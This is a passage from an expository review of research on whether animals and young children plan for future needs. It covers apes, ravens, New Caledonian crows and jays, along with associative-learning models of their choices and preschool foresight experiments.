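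William Roberts and Miranda Feeney proposed another explanation in 2009. As Bräuer and Call describe it, an ape may choose the right tool because it understands what the tool is good for, without expecting to use it an hour later. A person might similarly pocket a good penknife with no particular job in mind.

Suddendorf, Corballis and Collier-Baker criticised each of the four experiments in 2009 and maintained that apes had not shown the human kind of foresight. Osvath replied in 2010 that they had treated the experiments separately, although each was designed as a control for the others. He had a point, because an attraction to hoses could explain the first two experiments but not the fourth, while an ability to recognise useful objects could explain the fourth but would not by itself make an ape give up its favourite fruit. Someone who rejects planning therefore has to combine several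 explanations, but these are compatible, since an ape may well have learned to value hoses and also recognise a useful tube when it sees one. With only three animals, it is also hard to tell whether the same apes produced all four results.

Whichever side is right about planning, the hose and the fruit served the same need, because the ape gave up a little fruit now to get more later.

### Swapping a piece of metal for a banana

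Dufour and Sterck (2008), in *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task*, gave chimpanzees two tests. The first was a tool test modelled on Mulcahy and Call's. In the second, the chimpanzees had to collect an object that a person would exchange for food an hour later. Three chimpanzees passed the tool test, but none passed the exchange test, although they had practised exchanging the objects many times without a delay. Dufour and Sterck suggest that chimpanzees plan only when the benefit depends on their own actions rather than somebody else's.

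Osvath and Persson report that Suddendorf and Corballis later cited this failure as a sign that ape foresight is surprisingly poor. Osvath and Persson themselves argue that if apes simply collected whatever had earned them the most food, these chimpanzees should have grabbed the tokens. This counts against the simplest version of the learning explanation. A more careful version is still possible, because the tokens had earned food only when a person was there asking for them, and the chimpanzees may have learned to value them only in that situation.

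Osvath and Persson repeated the exchange test with two chimpanzees and two orangutans at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, where keepers routinely trade food for objects that the apes should not have. The apes needed only 5 to 14 training trials to learn to trade a strip of bent metal, rather than a rope, cloth or wooden rod, for about a fifth of a banana. In the delayed version, they chose objects in one place and met a different person in another place 15 minutes later. They could take a single object from a tray in one experiment, and as many as they liked from the floor of an otherwise empty room in the other.

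| Ape | Choice | Took the metal strip | Exchanged it | First trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manda (chimpanzee) | One object | 9 of 13 trials | 9 times | Took a different object |
| Naong (orangutan) | One object | 12 of 13 | 11 | Took the strip and exchanged it |
| Dunja (orangutan) | One object | 11 of 14 | Never | Took the strip but did not come to exchange it |
| Manda | Any number | 12 of 12 | 6 | Took the strip and two other objects |
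| Maria-Magdalena (chimpanzee) | Any number | 7 of 12 | 7 | Took all four objects |
| Naong | Any number | 7 of the 8 he entered for | 7 | Took the strip |

In the first experiment, Dunja took the strip back to Naong's enclosure each time, and he took it from her. In the second, she refused to enter the room. Osvath and Persson remark that she may have found Naong's company more rewarding than a fifth of a banana.

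The study shows that these apes could cope with the delay, contrary to what Dufour and Sterck's result had suggested, but how they did so is less clear. Manda took the wrong object on her first three trials and the right one on nine of the next ten, which looks like learning during the test. Naong chose the right object from the start, so he had not learned the delayed task by trial and error. But he had just been rewarded for handing over that strip, and could have picked it up for that reason alone. When a person later asked for it, he only had to remember that he had it. Osvath and Persson acknowledge that the choice and the later exchange may have been separate in this way.

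Monkeys have done worse on similar tasks. Osvath and Persson cite one study in which capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed to plan for an exchange, and another in which long-tailed macaques carried tools for later use only after extensive shaping. Ravens, however, have passed tests with both tools and tokens.

### Making tools before they are needed

Bräuer and Call designed their experiment partly to answer Roberts and Feeney. If apes just pick up useful objects, they should have no reason to pick up a plank, which is useless until somebody splits it.

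The 25 apes in the study were 14 chimpanzees, seven orangutans and four bonobos. Each faced a row of eight tubes. Pushing a stick into a tube made a grape drop out, but the ape could not get the stick back, so it needed a new one for each grape. While a panel blocked the tubes, the experimenter left the ape alone for eight minutes with two soft wooden boards from which it could make sticks. The ape then had either 120 or 50 seconds to use its sticks or make more. In one condition all eight tubes held a grape, and in another only one did. In a third, the tubes were empty and eight grapes lay on a table, where the ape could pick them up by hand once the experimenter removed a barrier.

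The apes made sticks in advance on more trials when there were eight grapes in the tubes than in either of the other conditions. But they made fewer than two sticks per trial on average, when eight would have been ideal. They did not prepare more when given less time to use the sticks. In a 2023 paper, *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Musgrave, Koni and colleagues report that critics think this shows how little attention apes pay to the details of a future task.

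Bräuer and Call suggest, more charitably, that skilled apes had little need to stock up because they could make a stick in five to ten seconds. In the 50-second version, apes got no more grapes when they had prepared sticks than when they had not, which weakens the case that reward during the test taught them to prepare. Apes might also know that they will need a tool but be unable to work out how many.

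The apes may still have split the boards as a learned response to seeing a grape in a tube. During training, they had split boards and pushed the pieces into tubes when there was a grape inside, and in the test the grapes were in view throughout the eight minutes. Bräuer and Call argue that the mere presence of grapes cannot be the cause, because there were grapes in every condition. But the apes had never needed a stick to get grapes on a table. Stronger evidence is that the apes didn't try to use their sticks while the panel was in place, which suggests that they understood they had to wait. Researchers could test whether apes can prepare without seeing the grapes by teaching them a signal for where the grapes will be, then hiding the grapes during the eight minutes.

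### A use for the tool, or an appetite for the grapes?

All these experiments share the weakness of the spoon test, because the experimenters kept the apes from using the tool right away but didn't change their appetite for the food. An ape that wants grapes now, and knows it can use the pipe to get them, already has a reason to take the pipe. Keeping it for an hour can require memory, patience and an understanding of tools, but the ape doesn't have to know that its appetite will ever change.

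The researchers largely agree on the facts. Bräuer and Call write that their apes were probably highly motivated to get the grapes while making the tools, and Osvath and Persson say they did not set out to study actions unrelated to the ape's current state of mind. They disagree mostly because of the word "need". Bräuer and Call also say their apes were anticipating future needs, by which they mean the need for sticks, not a change in appetite.

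Wild apes provide many more examples of carrying tools ahead of time, with the same limitation. Musgrave and colleagues watched a year of video from termite nests in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo. Adult chimpanzees brought 120 of their 143 fishing probes and obtained the rest at the nest. They brought only 4 of their 21 puncturing sticks, which are sturdier and often lie at the nest from earlier visits. The chimpanzees seem to carry what they are unlikely to find on arrival. Musgrave and colleagues assumed from the outset that the chimpanzees were planning for a current need, either hunger or a desire for termites.

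A newer study of captive bonobos doesn't settle the question either. In *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues (2026) gave 48 bonobos at a sanctuary near Kinshasa a log with peanut butter at the bottom of deep holes. Over eight or nine days, 28 of the bonobos arrived with a stick or material for making one, a total of 94 times, and they did so more often as the days went by. Zanutto and colleagues count this as planning, and some of it probably was. But bonobos at this sanctuary also drag branches around for other reasons, and the first animal in each group to arrive with suitable material did not make a tool from it. Counting how often the bonobos carried sticks when there was no log would show how many of the 94 arrivals to attribute to planning. The study also did not manipulate hunger.

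### The chimpanzee that stockpiled stones

Santino, the dominant male chimpanzee at Furuvik, may have prepared for a state of mind he was not yet in. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) recounts that in 1997 he began throwing unusually large numbers of stones at visitors. Keepers found five piles of stones on the shore of his island, facing the public. A keeper then hid to watch him in the mornings and saw him take stones from the moat and pile them up, hours before he threw them. From 1998 he also broke pieces off the island's concrete surface and added them to the piles.

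Osvath's 2009 account of this covered about a decade. According to *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness*, he argued that an animal is planning for a future state only if its main state of mind while preparing differs from the one it will be in later. The chimpanzee Santino was calm when he gathered stones and agitated when he threw them. National Geographic's *Chimpanzee collects ammo for “premeditated” tourist-stoning* likewise describes him as planning for a predicted state of mind rather than his present one.

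Like hunger, agitation is an internal state, and it makes a stone worth having, so the case bears on the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly than the tool experiments do. Its main weakness is that nobody recorded how the first piles came about. Santino might have moved some stones for another reason, found them useful when visitors arrived, and repeated what had worked. Osvath and Karvonen reply that this would not explain how elaborate the behaviour became, including how he came to make concrete missiles, but years of successful throwing could explain much of it.

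They therefore watched him closely from the start of the 2010 season. On the first day he made aggressive displays before trying to throw, and each time the guide moved the visitors back. Later that day he walked towards them with two pieces of concrete in his hand, stopped to pick an apple out of the water, took a bite and suddenly threw. The next day, after two more failed attempts, he fetched a heap of hay from indoors, put it near the visitors' area and placed missiles under it. An hour later he sat next to the hay, and when the group came near he threw one without warning. Neither the researchers nor the keepers had seen him hide missiles before. Over the season they recovered 46 missiles, 35 of them hidden under hay, behind logs or behind a rock.

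Osvath and Karvonen probably saw Santino's first hay heap, so prior reward for that particular trick is unlikely to explain it. But in 2010 he prepared hiding places only on days when he had already seen visitors, so he may still have wanted to throw things at them. His earlier stone piles, which he made before the zoo opened for the day, are a better example of preparing for a state he was not yet in, but there is no record of how he began making them.

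The 2010 observations also suggest that Santino's state was hard to judge from his appearance. He displayed before seven of the eight throws or attempts with visible missiles, but before none of the eight throws from hiding places. He could evidently look calm while intending to throw, so his calm in the mornings of earlier years is poor evidence that he had no wish to throw stones at the time. Measuring a hormone such as cortisol in the mornings might give better evidence of his arousal than his expression did.

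### Going to bed near breakfast

Wild chimpanzees also seem to prepare for the next morning. Janmaat (2014) and three colleagues followed five females in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire for 275 days. When the next day's breakfast was fruit that would soon be gone, such as figs, the females tended to build their sleeping nests in its direction. They also left these nests earlier, often in the dark, as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *The early chimp gets the fig* reports. A later paper, *What animals do not do or fail to find*, adds that they set out early for figs only when the trees were far away, and so reached them at about the same time as nearby ones. They seem to have allowed for the journey.

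Janmaat and colleagues counted only the first visit to each breakfast tree, so that a chimpanzee could not be repeating yesterday's successful trip. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, point out that this doesn't rule out the influence of what adult females had learned in the forest before the study began. They also think a present desire for food probably drives the route-planning, in which case it would not refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

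Present hunger seems to explain the early departures, since a chimpanzee leaving its nest at dawn has not eaten all night. But a female that has fed all day may be full when she builds her nest, and if so, putting it on the way to the figs would serve a hunger she will not feel until morning. Nobody measured how hungry the females were in the evening, though. Choosing one tree over another also takes little extra effort, so even a faint remaining interest in figs might influence the choice.

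*Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* reports similar evidence from wild male orangutans, whose loud calls indicate which way they will travel over about the next day. This suggests that they choose their direction well ahead, but not that they travel to meet a need they don't yet have.

### Choosing between two tools

To close the gap, experimenters would have to make an ape want one thing when it chooses a tool and another when it can use the tool. Thirst would be a natural choice, because the squirrel monkeys gave up dates to get water back sooner. The evidence from that experiment is also a little stronger than it might seem, since Bräuer and Call report that the monkeys went back to preferring the larger helping when water was available, so they had not simply learned to dislike that helping. However, many research zoos never deprive apes of water, and filling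 them up with one food or drink is easier to justify.

Suppose that apes already know how to suck juice from one device with a hose and push grapes out of another with a stick. For a week, they spend each afternoon in a room with both devices but no tools. At lunch each day, half of them get as many grapes as they want, and the other half get as much juice as they want. They learn what they will want in the afternoon, but get no chance to bring a tool.

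Then, one morning, every ape drinks juice until it refuses more. In a different room, out of sight of the devices, it can choose a hose or a stick to keep until the afternoon. If the apes follow their current appetite, they should all choose the stick. An ape that expects grapes for lunch, and anticipates how they will change its appetite, should take the hose, even though it has just refused the juice that the hose would get it. An ape that expects juice for lunch should take the stick. The experimenters would also have to check after lunch that the apes' appetites had changed as intended.

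Only each ape's first, untrained choice would count. One choice per ape is little data, but Bräuer and Call tested 25 animals. If there were 12 apes in each group and they were equally likely to pick either tool, at least ten of the 12 that expected grapes would take the hose only about 2% of the time.

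## Can learning from past rewards explain the results without foresight?

In most of the experiments so far, the animals may simply have repeated actions that had been rewarded before. This explanation is hard to judge without calculating how much an animal could have learned from rewards by a given trial, so researchers have written it as equations and run simulated apes, ravens and jays through the published experiments.

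### Two ways to learn from reward

In model-free learning, an agent keeps a score for each action in each situation, adjusts it after every outcome, and favours actions with high scores. In model-based learning, the agent stores what each action leads to and works out the action's worth when it has to choose. Suppose a commuter hears on the radio that the road beyond the bridge has closed. A commuter relying on stored scores will still head for the bridge, because crossing it has always gone well, while one who works out where the bridge leads will take another route that same morning.

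Brea and colleagues add a third approach, in which the agent keeps an ordered record of past events and replays parts of it. It can use the replay to repeat what worked, adjust its scores or improve its knowledge of what leads to what.

Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less once the pellets it delivered disgusted them, so they seem capable of some model-based choice. It is less clear whether apes and birds use model-based choice when they prepare for future needs.

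Model-free learning could reinforce preparation, even though picking up a tool produces no food until several actions later, because a stimulus that regularly comes before a reward can become rewarding itself. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) gives the example of a rabbit that has often heard a click just before food. The rabbit will learn new behaviour that produces only the click. Whatever reliably comes before the click can then become rewarding too, so value spreads backwards from the food to earlier and earlier steps.

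### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised ravens. Ravens store food, but they don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. The study could therefore look for planning outside food-storing, as sceptics of the jay experiments had demanded. (The ravens did hide the objects during the delay, so their storing habit still played a part, but it doesn't explain which objects they took.)

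In the tool test, the ravens had five training trials in which a stone released food from a box. They also handled other objects and could learn that these did not work. The next day they saw the box with food in it but had no stone, and the experimenters took it away in front of them. An hour later, in a different place, each bird could choose one item from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. The experimenters brought the box back 15 minutes after that. In the bartering test, the birds first had 35 training trials in which they swapped a bottle cap for food. They then had to pick the cap from a tray and keep it until the person who traded with them appeared.

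In some of the later tests, the tray also held a small piece of food. The ravens always took this food when there was no stone or cap to choose. The table lists the tests in the order the birds took them, according to Lind.

| Wait before use | Small food on the tray | Took the stone | Took the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 choices | 143 of 144 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
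| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens usually used the object they had taken. After the 17-hour wait, they took the stone and used it successfully on 89% of trials, and exchanged the cap on 96%. On the first trial of each 15-minute test without food on the tray, they took the useful object all eight times and later used it six times. Kabadayi and Osvath infer from these first trials that the ravens had not formed a habit during the test.

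That is true, but the ravens could have formed a preference before the test. In Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?* (2017), the psychologists Alex Taylor and Jonathan Redshaw object that the birds may simply have learned to associate the tool with good food. The stone and the cap had earned them food throughout training, while the other objects never had. So even on the first test trial, the birds already had experience with the best object on the tray. Osvath and Persson had already accepted the same possibility for their apes.

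Kabadayi (2017) answers in *Planning and inhibition in corvids* that if the object had value of its own, the ravens should always have chosen it over a small piece of food. They took the stone or cap on about 73% of trials when they had to wait 15 minutes to use it, and on all trials when they could use it at once. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that the birds were judging how long they would have to wait for the reward. However, the test without a wait came last, when the birds had had the most practice. They also walked past the box or the trading partner just before choosing, which could have reminded them what the object was for. And Lind's model shows that an object's learned value need not be high enough for the birds to choose it every time.

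### How a tool can become worth more than food

Lind's model stores two kinds of value. The first, *v*, is the value of responding to a stimulus S with a behaviour B. The second, *w*, is the learned value of the stimulus itself. When an animal meets S, does B and then meets a new stimulus S′, both values move towards what S′ is worth:

Δ*v*(S→B) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *v*(S→B)]

Δ*w*(S) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

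Here *u* is the inborn value of a stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a stone, and α is the learning rate. The animal then chooses among its possible behaviours with probability

P(B) = exp[β*v*(S→B)] / Σ exp[β*v*(S→B′)]

where the sum covers all the behaviours available. The larger β is, the more consistently the animal picks the behaviour with the highest value.

Lind sets the value of good food at 6 and of the small food at 2, with α = 0.2, β = 1 and every *v* starting at 1. To keep the example short, suppose *w* starts at 0, actions carry no penalty (Lind subtracts 0.1 for each) and the raven already values taking the small food at 2.

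On its first training run, the raven takes the stone and arrives at the box. The box's value is still 0, so the value of taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.8. The raven then uses the stone and gets food, which raises the value of the box from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second run, taking the stone leads to a box with a value of 1.2, so the value of taking the stone starts to rise. The last column shows how often the raven would then choose the stone if the tray held only the stone and the small food.

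| Training runs | Value of the box | Value of taking the stone | Chance of choosing the stone over food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 23% |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.90 | 48% |
| 10 | 5.36 | 3.85 | 86% |
| 20 | 5.93 | 5.60 | 97% |

After ten runs, the simulated raven usually passes up the food in front of it. It chooses only by comparing two stored numbers, 3.85 and 2, without predicting that the box will come back. An observer could mistake this for restraint for the sake of a better meal later.

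The result depends on *w*. Without it, the box never becomes valuable, so taking the stone leads to nothing of value, and after 20 runs the raven would choose the stone only 12% of the time. Lind also found that simulated animals without *w* could not reproduce the ape or the raven results.

The choice rule also weakens Kabadayi's argument. If taking the stone is worth one unit more than taking the small food, the rule predicts that a raven will choose the stone 73% of the time, which happens to be close to the actual rate. So an object can have a value of its own even if ravens choose the food instead about a quarter of the time.

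### How closely the simulations matched the animals

Lind simulated 500 animals for each study, using the same learning settings throughout. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real studies. The ravens had more training with the useful objects and had already learned that choosing the other objects brought no reward. Like the real apes, the simulated apes improved over the first two of Mulcahy and Call's experiments and did worse in the third, where they needed a hook instead of a pipe.

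The simulated ravens also did well at first, chose the useful object less often when there was food on the tray and a wait, and were nearly perfect when there was no wait. Lind attributes the near-perfect scores to how often taking the object led to food. Every choice of the object could lead straight to food when there was no wait, whereas with a wait, a bird took the object once without reward and got food only when it picked the object up again later.

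Several results fit less well. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones, perhaps because the real ravens had years of experience and the simulated ones started with none. In the bottle-cap test with food on the tray, the simulated ravens almost never took the small food, while the real ravens took it on 15 of 56 trials, and one of them took it on half of hers. The model doesn't include impatience, because it treats the wait as a series of uneventful minutes that hardly affects the stored values. Making delayed rewards count for less could bring the simulation closer to the real birds without adding foresight. The simulation fit worst in the ape control experiment where using the tool was unnecessary. Real apes brought back a suitable tool on only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the simulation predicted.

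Lind also had to guess at important quantities, including the animals' starting values. The food values of 6 and 2 are guesses because Kabadayi and Osvath had not measured how much more the ravens liked the better food. The simulated animals already knew how to hold objects and move between rooms, so the model explains more about which object an ape picks than about why it carries the object back an hour later, which was much of what impressed people about the ape study.

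Lind concludes only that associative learning cannot be ruled out as a complete explanation of the two studies. Hampton, in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (2019), writes more bluntly that the raven report "does not demonstrate planning in ravens". Osvath and Kabadayi replied to earlier critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). As Lind quotes them, they define flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal cannot currently perceive, in areas where it has no predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens also satisfy this definition, because it describes only what the behaviour achieves. The critics are asking how the animal arrives at that behaviour.

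### Crows that needed a different tool each time

A stored value for each object helps little when several objects are valuable and the one the animal needs keeps changing. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) used this idea to design a stricter test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. Their team deliberately included researchers who had disagreed about animal planning, among them Clayton, Suddendorf and Taylor.

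The crows learned to use three tools, each with its own device. A stick got meat out of a tube, a stone made a platform collapse, and a hook dropped into a slot set off a food dispenser. They then learned a sequence of events using only the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for one minute, then moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could choose one of five things: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a piece of food. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the tube.

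On some training trials, the tube held meat and the crow could choose a small piece of apple instead of a tool. Crows prefer meat, so the stick was the right choice. On other trials, the apple was in the tube and the meat was among the five things, so the best choice was to take the meat at once. In the test, the experimenters replaced the tube with the platform on some trials and the dispenser on others. The crows had never been through the sequence with either device.

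Nine crows started training, but three did not learn to use the tools well enough and two did not learn the sequence. The remaining four chose correctly on 9, 7, 7 and 3 of their ten test trials. Guessing among the five items would give about two. The crows may have learned during training to ignore the ball and the food, which would leave only three options. Even then, a guessing crow would score seven or more only about 2% of the time. The four crows showed no sign of improving during the test, so they probably didn't learn the right choices from the rewards they got in it.

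Boeckle and colleagues compare this with a 2018 study by Dickerson and others, in which children saw a problem and later chose between two objects that both had high value. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered which problem they had seen. They could presumably have passed an ordinary spoon test by picking the only valuable object. Three of the crows did more than pick the tool most closely associated with food. That tool was the stick, which had earned them meat throughout the training sequence.

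Model-free learning can still explain the crows' choices if a memory can serve as part of the stimulus. The crows had already used the stone with the platform and the hook with the dispenser, so remembering the platform could prompt a crow to take the stone, just as seeing it would. In Lind's notation, S would be "a stone on offer after seeing the platform". The crow would have to remember the platform for five minutes, but wouldn't have to expect to see it again. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely, but accept that they cannot completely rule it out. Their study doesn't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because it didn't change the crows' appetite for meat between choosing the tool and using it.

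### When the first choice would be informative

Redshaw suggested to Scientific American that researchers destroy the box in front of the ravens. Boeckle and colleagues propose a similar test for crows. The test would work like devaluing the rats' pellets, because the bird would learn, without picking up the tool again, that it was useless.

In Lind's model, the raven from the table would value taking the stone at 5.60 after 20 runs. Seeing the wrecked box might lower the box's value, but the value of taking the stone cannot change until the raven next takes it. The raven would therefore still choose the stone over the small food 97% of the time, and 92% of the time even after taking it once and getting nothing. A model-based raven with the same choice rule would work out that the stone now leads to nothing and would take it only 12% of the time on its first opportunity. A comparison group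 should watch the experimenters destroy a different box, in case seeing any box destroyed makes ravens less likely to take stones.

Success with an unfamiliar object can also help distinguish foresight from learning through past rewards, because those rewards have not given the object any value. The apes that chose a new tube are the best example so far, but a tool that worked like the familiar hose and looked nothing like it would be a stricter test.

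Zentall describes a way to test whether animals remember things they were not trained to remember. Pigeons first learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green one if they had not. Later, the experimenters unexpectedly showed them the two lights during a different task. The pigeons chose the correct light on more than 66% of trials, and on more than 80% when the food or its absence was a surprise. The experiment tested memory, but a planning test could use the same idea. Animals could learn in passing which tool opens which box, and only later face a choice that depends on that information.

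### A simulated jay with hunger and memory

Lind left food-storing out because the model had no way to represent hunger. Brea and colleagues built a model-free learner for jays that represents hunger. Apart from the rule for learning from recovered food, discussed earlier with the satiety experiments, their model consists mainly of a set of hunger levels and a memory for hidden food.

The simulated jay has a separate hunger level *h* for each food, between 0 and 1. While there is some of that food in its stomach, *h* falls towards 0. Once the food is gone, *h* rises again at the rate

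d*h*/d*t* = (1 − *h*) / τ

where τ is a time constant of between 50 and 300 minutes. With τ at 100 minutes, a full bird's hunger reaches 0.63 after 100 minutes and takes more than seven and a half hours to reach 0.99.

The memory links each hiding place to the food hidden there. The link starts in the first of seven layers and moves to later layers as the days pass, so when the bird sees the place, the layer that responds shows roughly how old the food is. The bird also learns how fresh each food tends to be at each age.

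Learning from past rewards is enough to reproduce one of the hardest memory experiments. In the experiment, jays hid peanuts and crickets in a different tray on each of three days. On days four and five they got the first two trays back and found that three-day-old crickets had rotted, although earlier crickets had stayed fresh that long. On day six they got the third tray and searched less for crickets than for peanuts, even though they had not found a rotten cricket in it. In the model, each rotten cricket lowers the expected freshness of all crickets of that age. If each discovery moves that expectation halfway to zero, it falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The bird therefore searches less for crickets in the third tray, without having to relive the day it hid them.

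Wild jays have far more to remember. In *Remembering the “when”*, Brea, Modirshanechi and Gerstner (2026) simulated about 20,000 hidings of three kinds of food at 1,000 possible places and found that memories of this general type still worked well. This makes the memory part of the model more believable, but it has no bearing on whether jays plan.

### Which experiments the model reproduces

Brea and colleagues fitted the model to 28 published experiments, including five on specific satiety, 11 on memory and 11 on planning. They also removed parts of it to see which results depended on them. Modelling hunger alone was enough to fit the satiety experiments. Fitting the memory experiments also required the memory for hidden food, and fitting the planning experiments required letting experience change where the bird stored each food.

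With the same number of birds as the original studies, the simulations matched the published results only about half the time. Even a correct model might do no better if those studies were small. For example, if an experiment has two independent tests, each with a 70% chance of detecting a real effect, both tests would succeed only 49% of the time.

No single group of settings worked for all 28 experiments, so Brea and colleagues fitted almost every experiment separately. They suggest that the season or other unmeasured influences may have changed the birds' behaviour from one experiment to the next. Separate fitting makes the model much more flexible, so a good match is less impressive.

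Brea and colleagues also built a model that plans. It records which trays the bird saw, how hungry the bird was and what it found. Before the bird hides food, the model searches for past moments that resemble the present, replays what happened next and favours places where things turned out well. This model fit the published results about as well as the model-free one. Brea and colleagues conclude that mental time travel is not necessary to explain the experiments, but the results also cannot show which model is closer to a real jay. They propose an experiment that should distinguish the two models with a moderate number of birds.

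### The breakfast result

The rule that Brea and colleagues added for Raby's breakfast experiment depends on hunger alone. While a simulated jay is in a place and its hunger for a food is above 0.99, its tendency to store that food there, *w*, slowly rises:

d*w*/d*t* = (1 − *w*) / τ′

where τ′ is between 100 and 500 minutes. Suppose that τ′ is 300 minutes and *w* starts at 0.3. Three hungry mornings of two hours each would raise *w* for the bare room to about 0.79. In the breakfast room the bird soon eats and its hunger drops, so *w* stays close to 0.3. When whole nuts arrive on the sixth evening, the bird hides more of them in the bare room, even though it doesn't represent the next morning at all. The rule also covers the experiment with peanuts and kibble, because a jay that has eaten only peanuts in a room is still hungry for kibble there.

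This is a version of the compensatory caching hypothesis in which the bird responds to hunger it has felt in a place, not to food it has found there. The difference matters for the Eurasian jays tested by Amodio and colleagues, which had gone without food for only about an hour and a half before each session. Even with the shortest τ the model allows, the hunger of a bird that had been full would have reached only about 0.83 by then, too low for the rule to operate. The model should therefore predict that the jays would spread their nuts evenly over the three compartments, as they did. This experiment does not seem to have been among the 28, so the result is modest independent support for the rule.

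The Canada jay results are harder to explain, because the birds did the opposite of what the rule predicts. A small sample could more easily explain a missing effect than a reversed one.

The breakfast result is also weak evidence for the rule. Brea and colleagues included the rule to explain experiments in which birds recovered nothing during training. They could extract only five numbers from the published breakfast experiment, and their models had between eight and 45 parameters. A good fit therefore shows only that hunger and habit could have produced the jays' choice.

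### Which explanation is simpler?

Lind prefers associative models partly because researchers can simulate them and disprove them if they are wrong, whereas "higher-order" explanations exist only in words. That is a fair complaint about much of the writing on animal foresight, but planning can be simulated too, as Brea and colleagues' replay model shows. Lind also cites programs that beat human masters at Go to show what associative learning can achieve. But one of the cited papers has "deep neural networks and tree search" in its title. Tree search means working through possible moves and replies before choosing, so that program succeeded partly by looking ahead.

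Explaining a raven's choice by associative learning has the advantage of assuming no new ability, because researchers already know that most animals can learn from reward and that a click can become rewarding. But rats apparently work out what an action leads to, at least over a few seconds, so crediting ravens with something similar would not be extravagant. Not all clever behaviour comes from past reward, either. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a 2020 review, describes inexperienced chicks that get round a barrier by first moving away from what they want.

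Which account is simpler also depends on whether one counts the explanations needed for a single experiment or for all of them. Without foresight, the ravens, the crows and the two groups of jays each need a different explanation. Each explanation is modest, but the list is long, and someone who can add another for each new result will never have to give up the view that the results can be explained without foresight.

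Foresight could explain all these successes with one ability, but it doesn't easily explain the failures of Canada jays, Eurasian jays, rats and rhesus monkeys. To account for a failure, supporters of foresight have to say that the species lacks the ability, that the task overloaded the animals' memory or that the animals were too impatient. These additions may be correct, but they make foresight about as adjustable as the associative explanation it is supposed to replace.

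## Do humans pass the same test, and does passing it require imagining the future?

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can plan for needs they do not feel now. The claim about humans needs testing too. People do shop for supper after a large lunch, but weekly shopping is also a routine that has been rewarded hundreds of times, so a sceptic who explains the jays' choices by past reward could explain the shopper's in the same way. Psychologists have given children and adults tests much like those for jays and apes, and people do surprisingly poorly on some of them.

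### Children who fetch what a room lacks

*Making decisions with the future in mind* (Suddendorf and Busby Grant, 2005) proposed giving subjects a chance to act now for a need they do not currently have, and described a preliminary version for children. *The role of episodic and semantic memory in episodic foresight* (Martin-Ordas, Atance and Louw, 2012) explains how that version worked. Children aged 3, 4 and 5 saw a room with a puzzle board but no pieces, then played games in another room for five minutes. The experimenters then told them they were going back and let them take one of four items. The 4- and 5-year-olds, but not the 3-year-olds, chose the puzzle pieces more often than children who had not seen the board.

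In a 2011 experiment, children learned to open a box with a triangular key and got a sticker each time. The experimenter then pretended the key had broken. After 15 minutes in another room, the children could choose one of four keys to take back with them. Scarf and colleagues report that 65% of the 4-year-olds and 29% of the 3-year-olds chose the right one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The younger children may have had trouble remembering the problem. In a similar task with a locked treasure chest, 3-year-olds did steadily worse as the wait before choosing increased from zero to 15 and then 30 minutes.

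The children probably wanted the stickers the whole time, just as the apes wanted their grapes. Martin-Ordas, Atance and Louw knew of no spoon test for children that separated a future need from a present one. Scarf and colleagues argue that if such tests show mental time travel in children, they also show it in some apes. It is fair to ask for consistency, but the children had one trial and the apes had 14 to 17. Of the 19 great apes whose results Scarf and colleagues list, five (26%) took the right tool, kept it and brought it back on the first trial. That is close to the 3-year-olds' score, although the apes had to do more and nobody could tell them that they would be going back.

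Another task comes closer to testing whether children plan for a need they do not feel now. In *How do episodic and semantic memory contribute to episodic foresight*, Martin-Ordas, Atance and Caza (2014) describe a study in which children looked at photographs of places such as a waterfall or a desert, pretended that they were going there, and chose one of three things to take. The 3-, 4- and 5-year-olds chose correctly 74%, 91% and 97% of the time. A child sitting indoors is not wet, so they have no present need for a raincoat. However, they might choose it for the waterfall because both have to do with water, without thinking about getting wet.

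### Thirsty today, so water tomorrow

In *Preschoolers' Current Desires Warp Their Choices for the Future* (2006), Atance and Meltzoff used pretzels to make some children thirsty, so that what they wanted now would be a misleading guide to what they would want the next day. They tested 48 children, 16 each at ages 3, 4 and 5. Half got 36 small pretzel sticks to eat during a story, and ate about 23 on average. The experimenter then asked some of them whether they would like pretzels or water now, and asked others to pretend they were coming back the next day to play marbles and say what they would like then. The other half answered the same questions without having eaten any pretzels.

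| Group (12 children each) | Chose pretzels | Chose water |
|---|---|---|
| No pretzels eaten, asked about now | 10 | 2 |
| No pretzels eaten, asked about tomorrow | 10 | 2 |
| Pretzels eaten, asked about now | 3 | 9 |
| Pretzels eaten, asked about tomorrow | 1 | 11 |

The thirsty children chose for the next day as if they would still be thirsty. Misunderstanding the word "tomorrow" cannot explain this, because seven of the eight who correctly answered both questions about its meaning still chose water.

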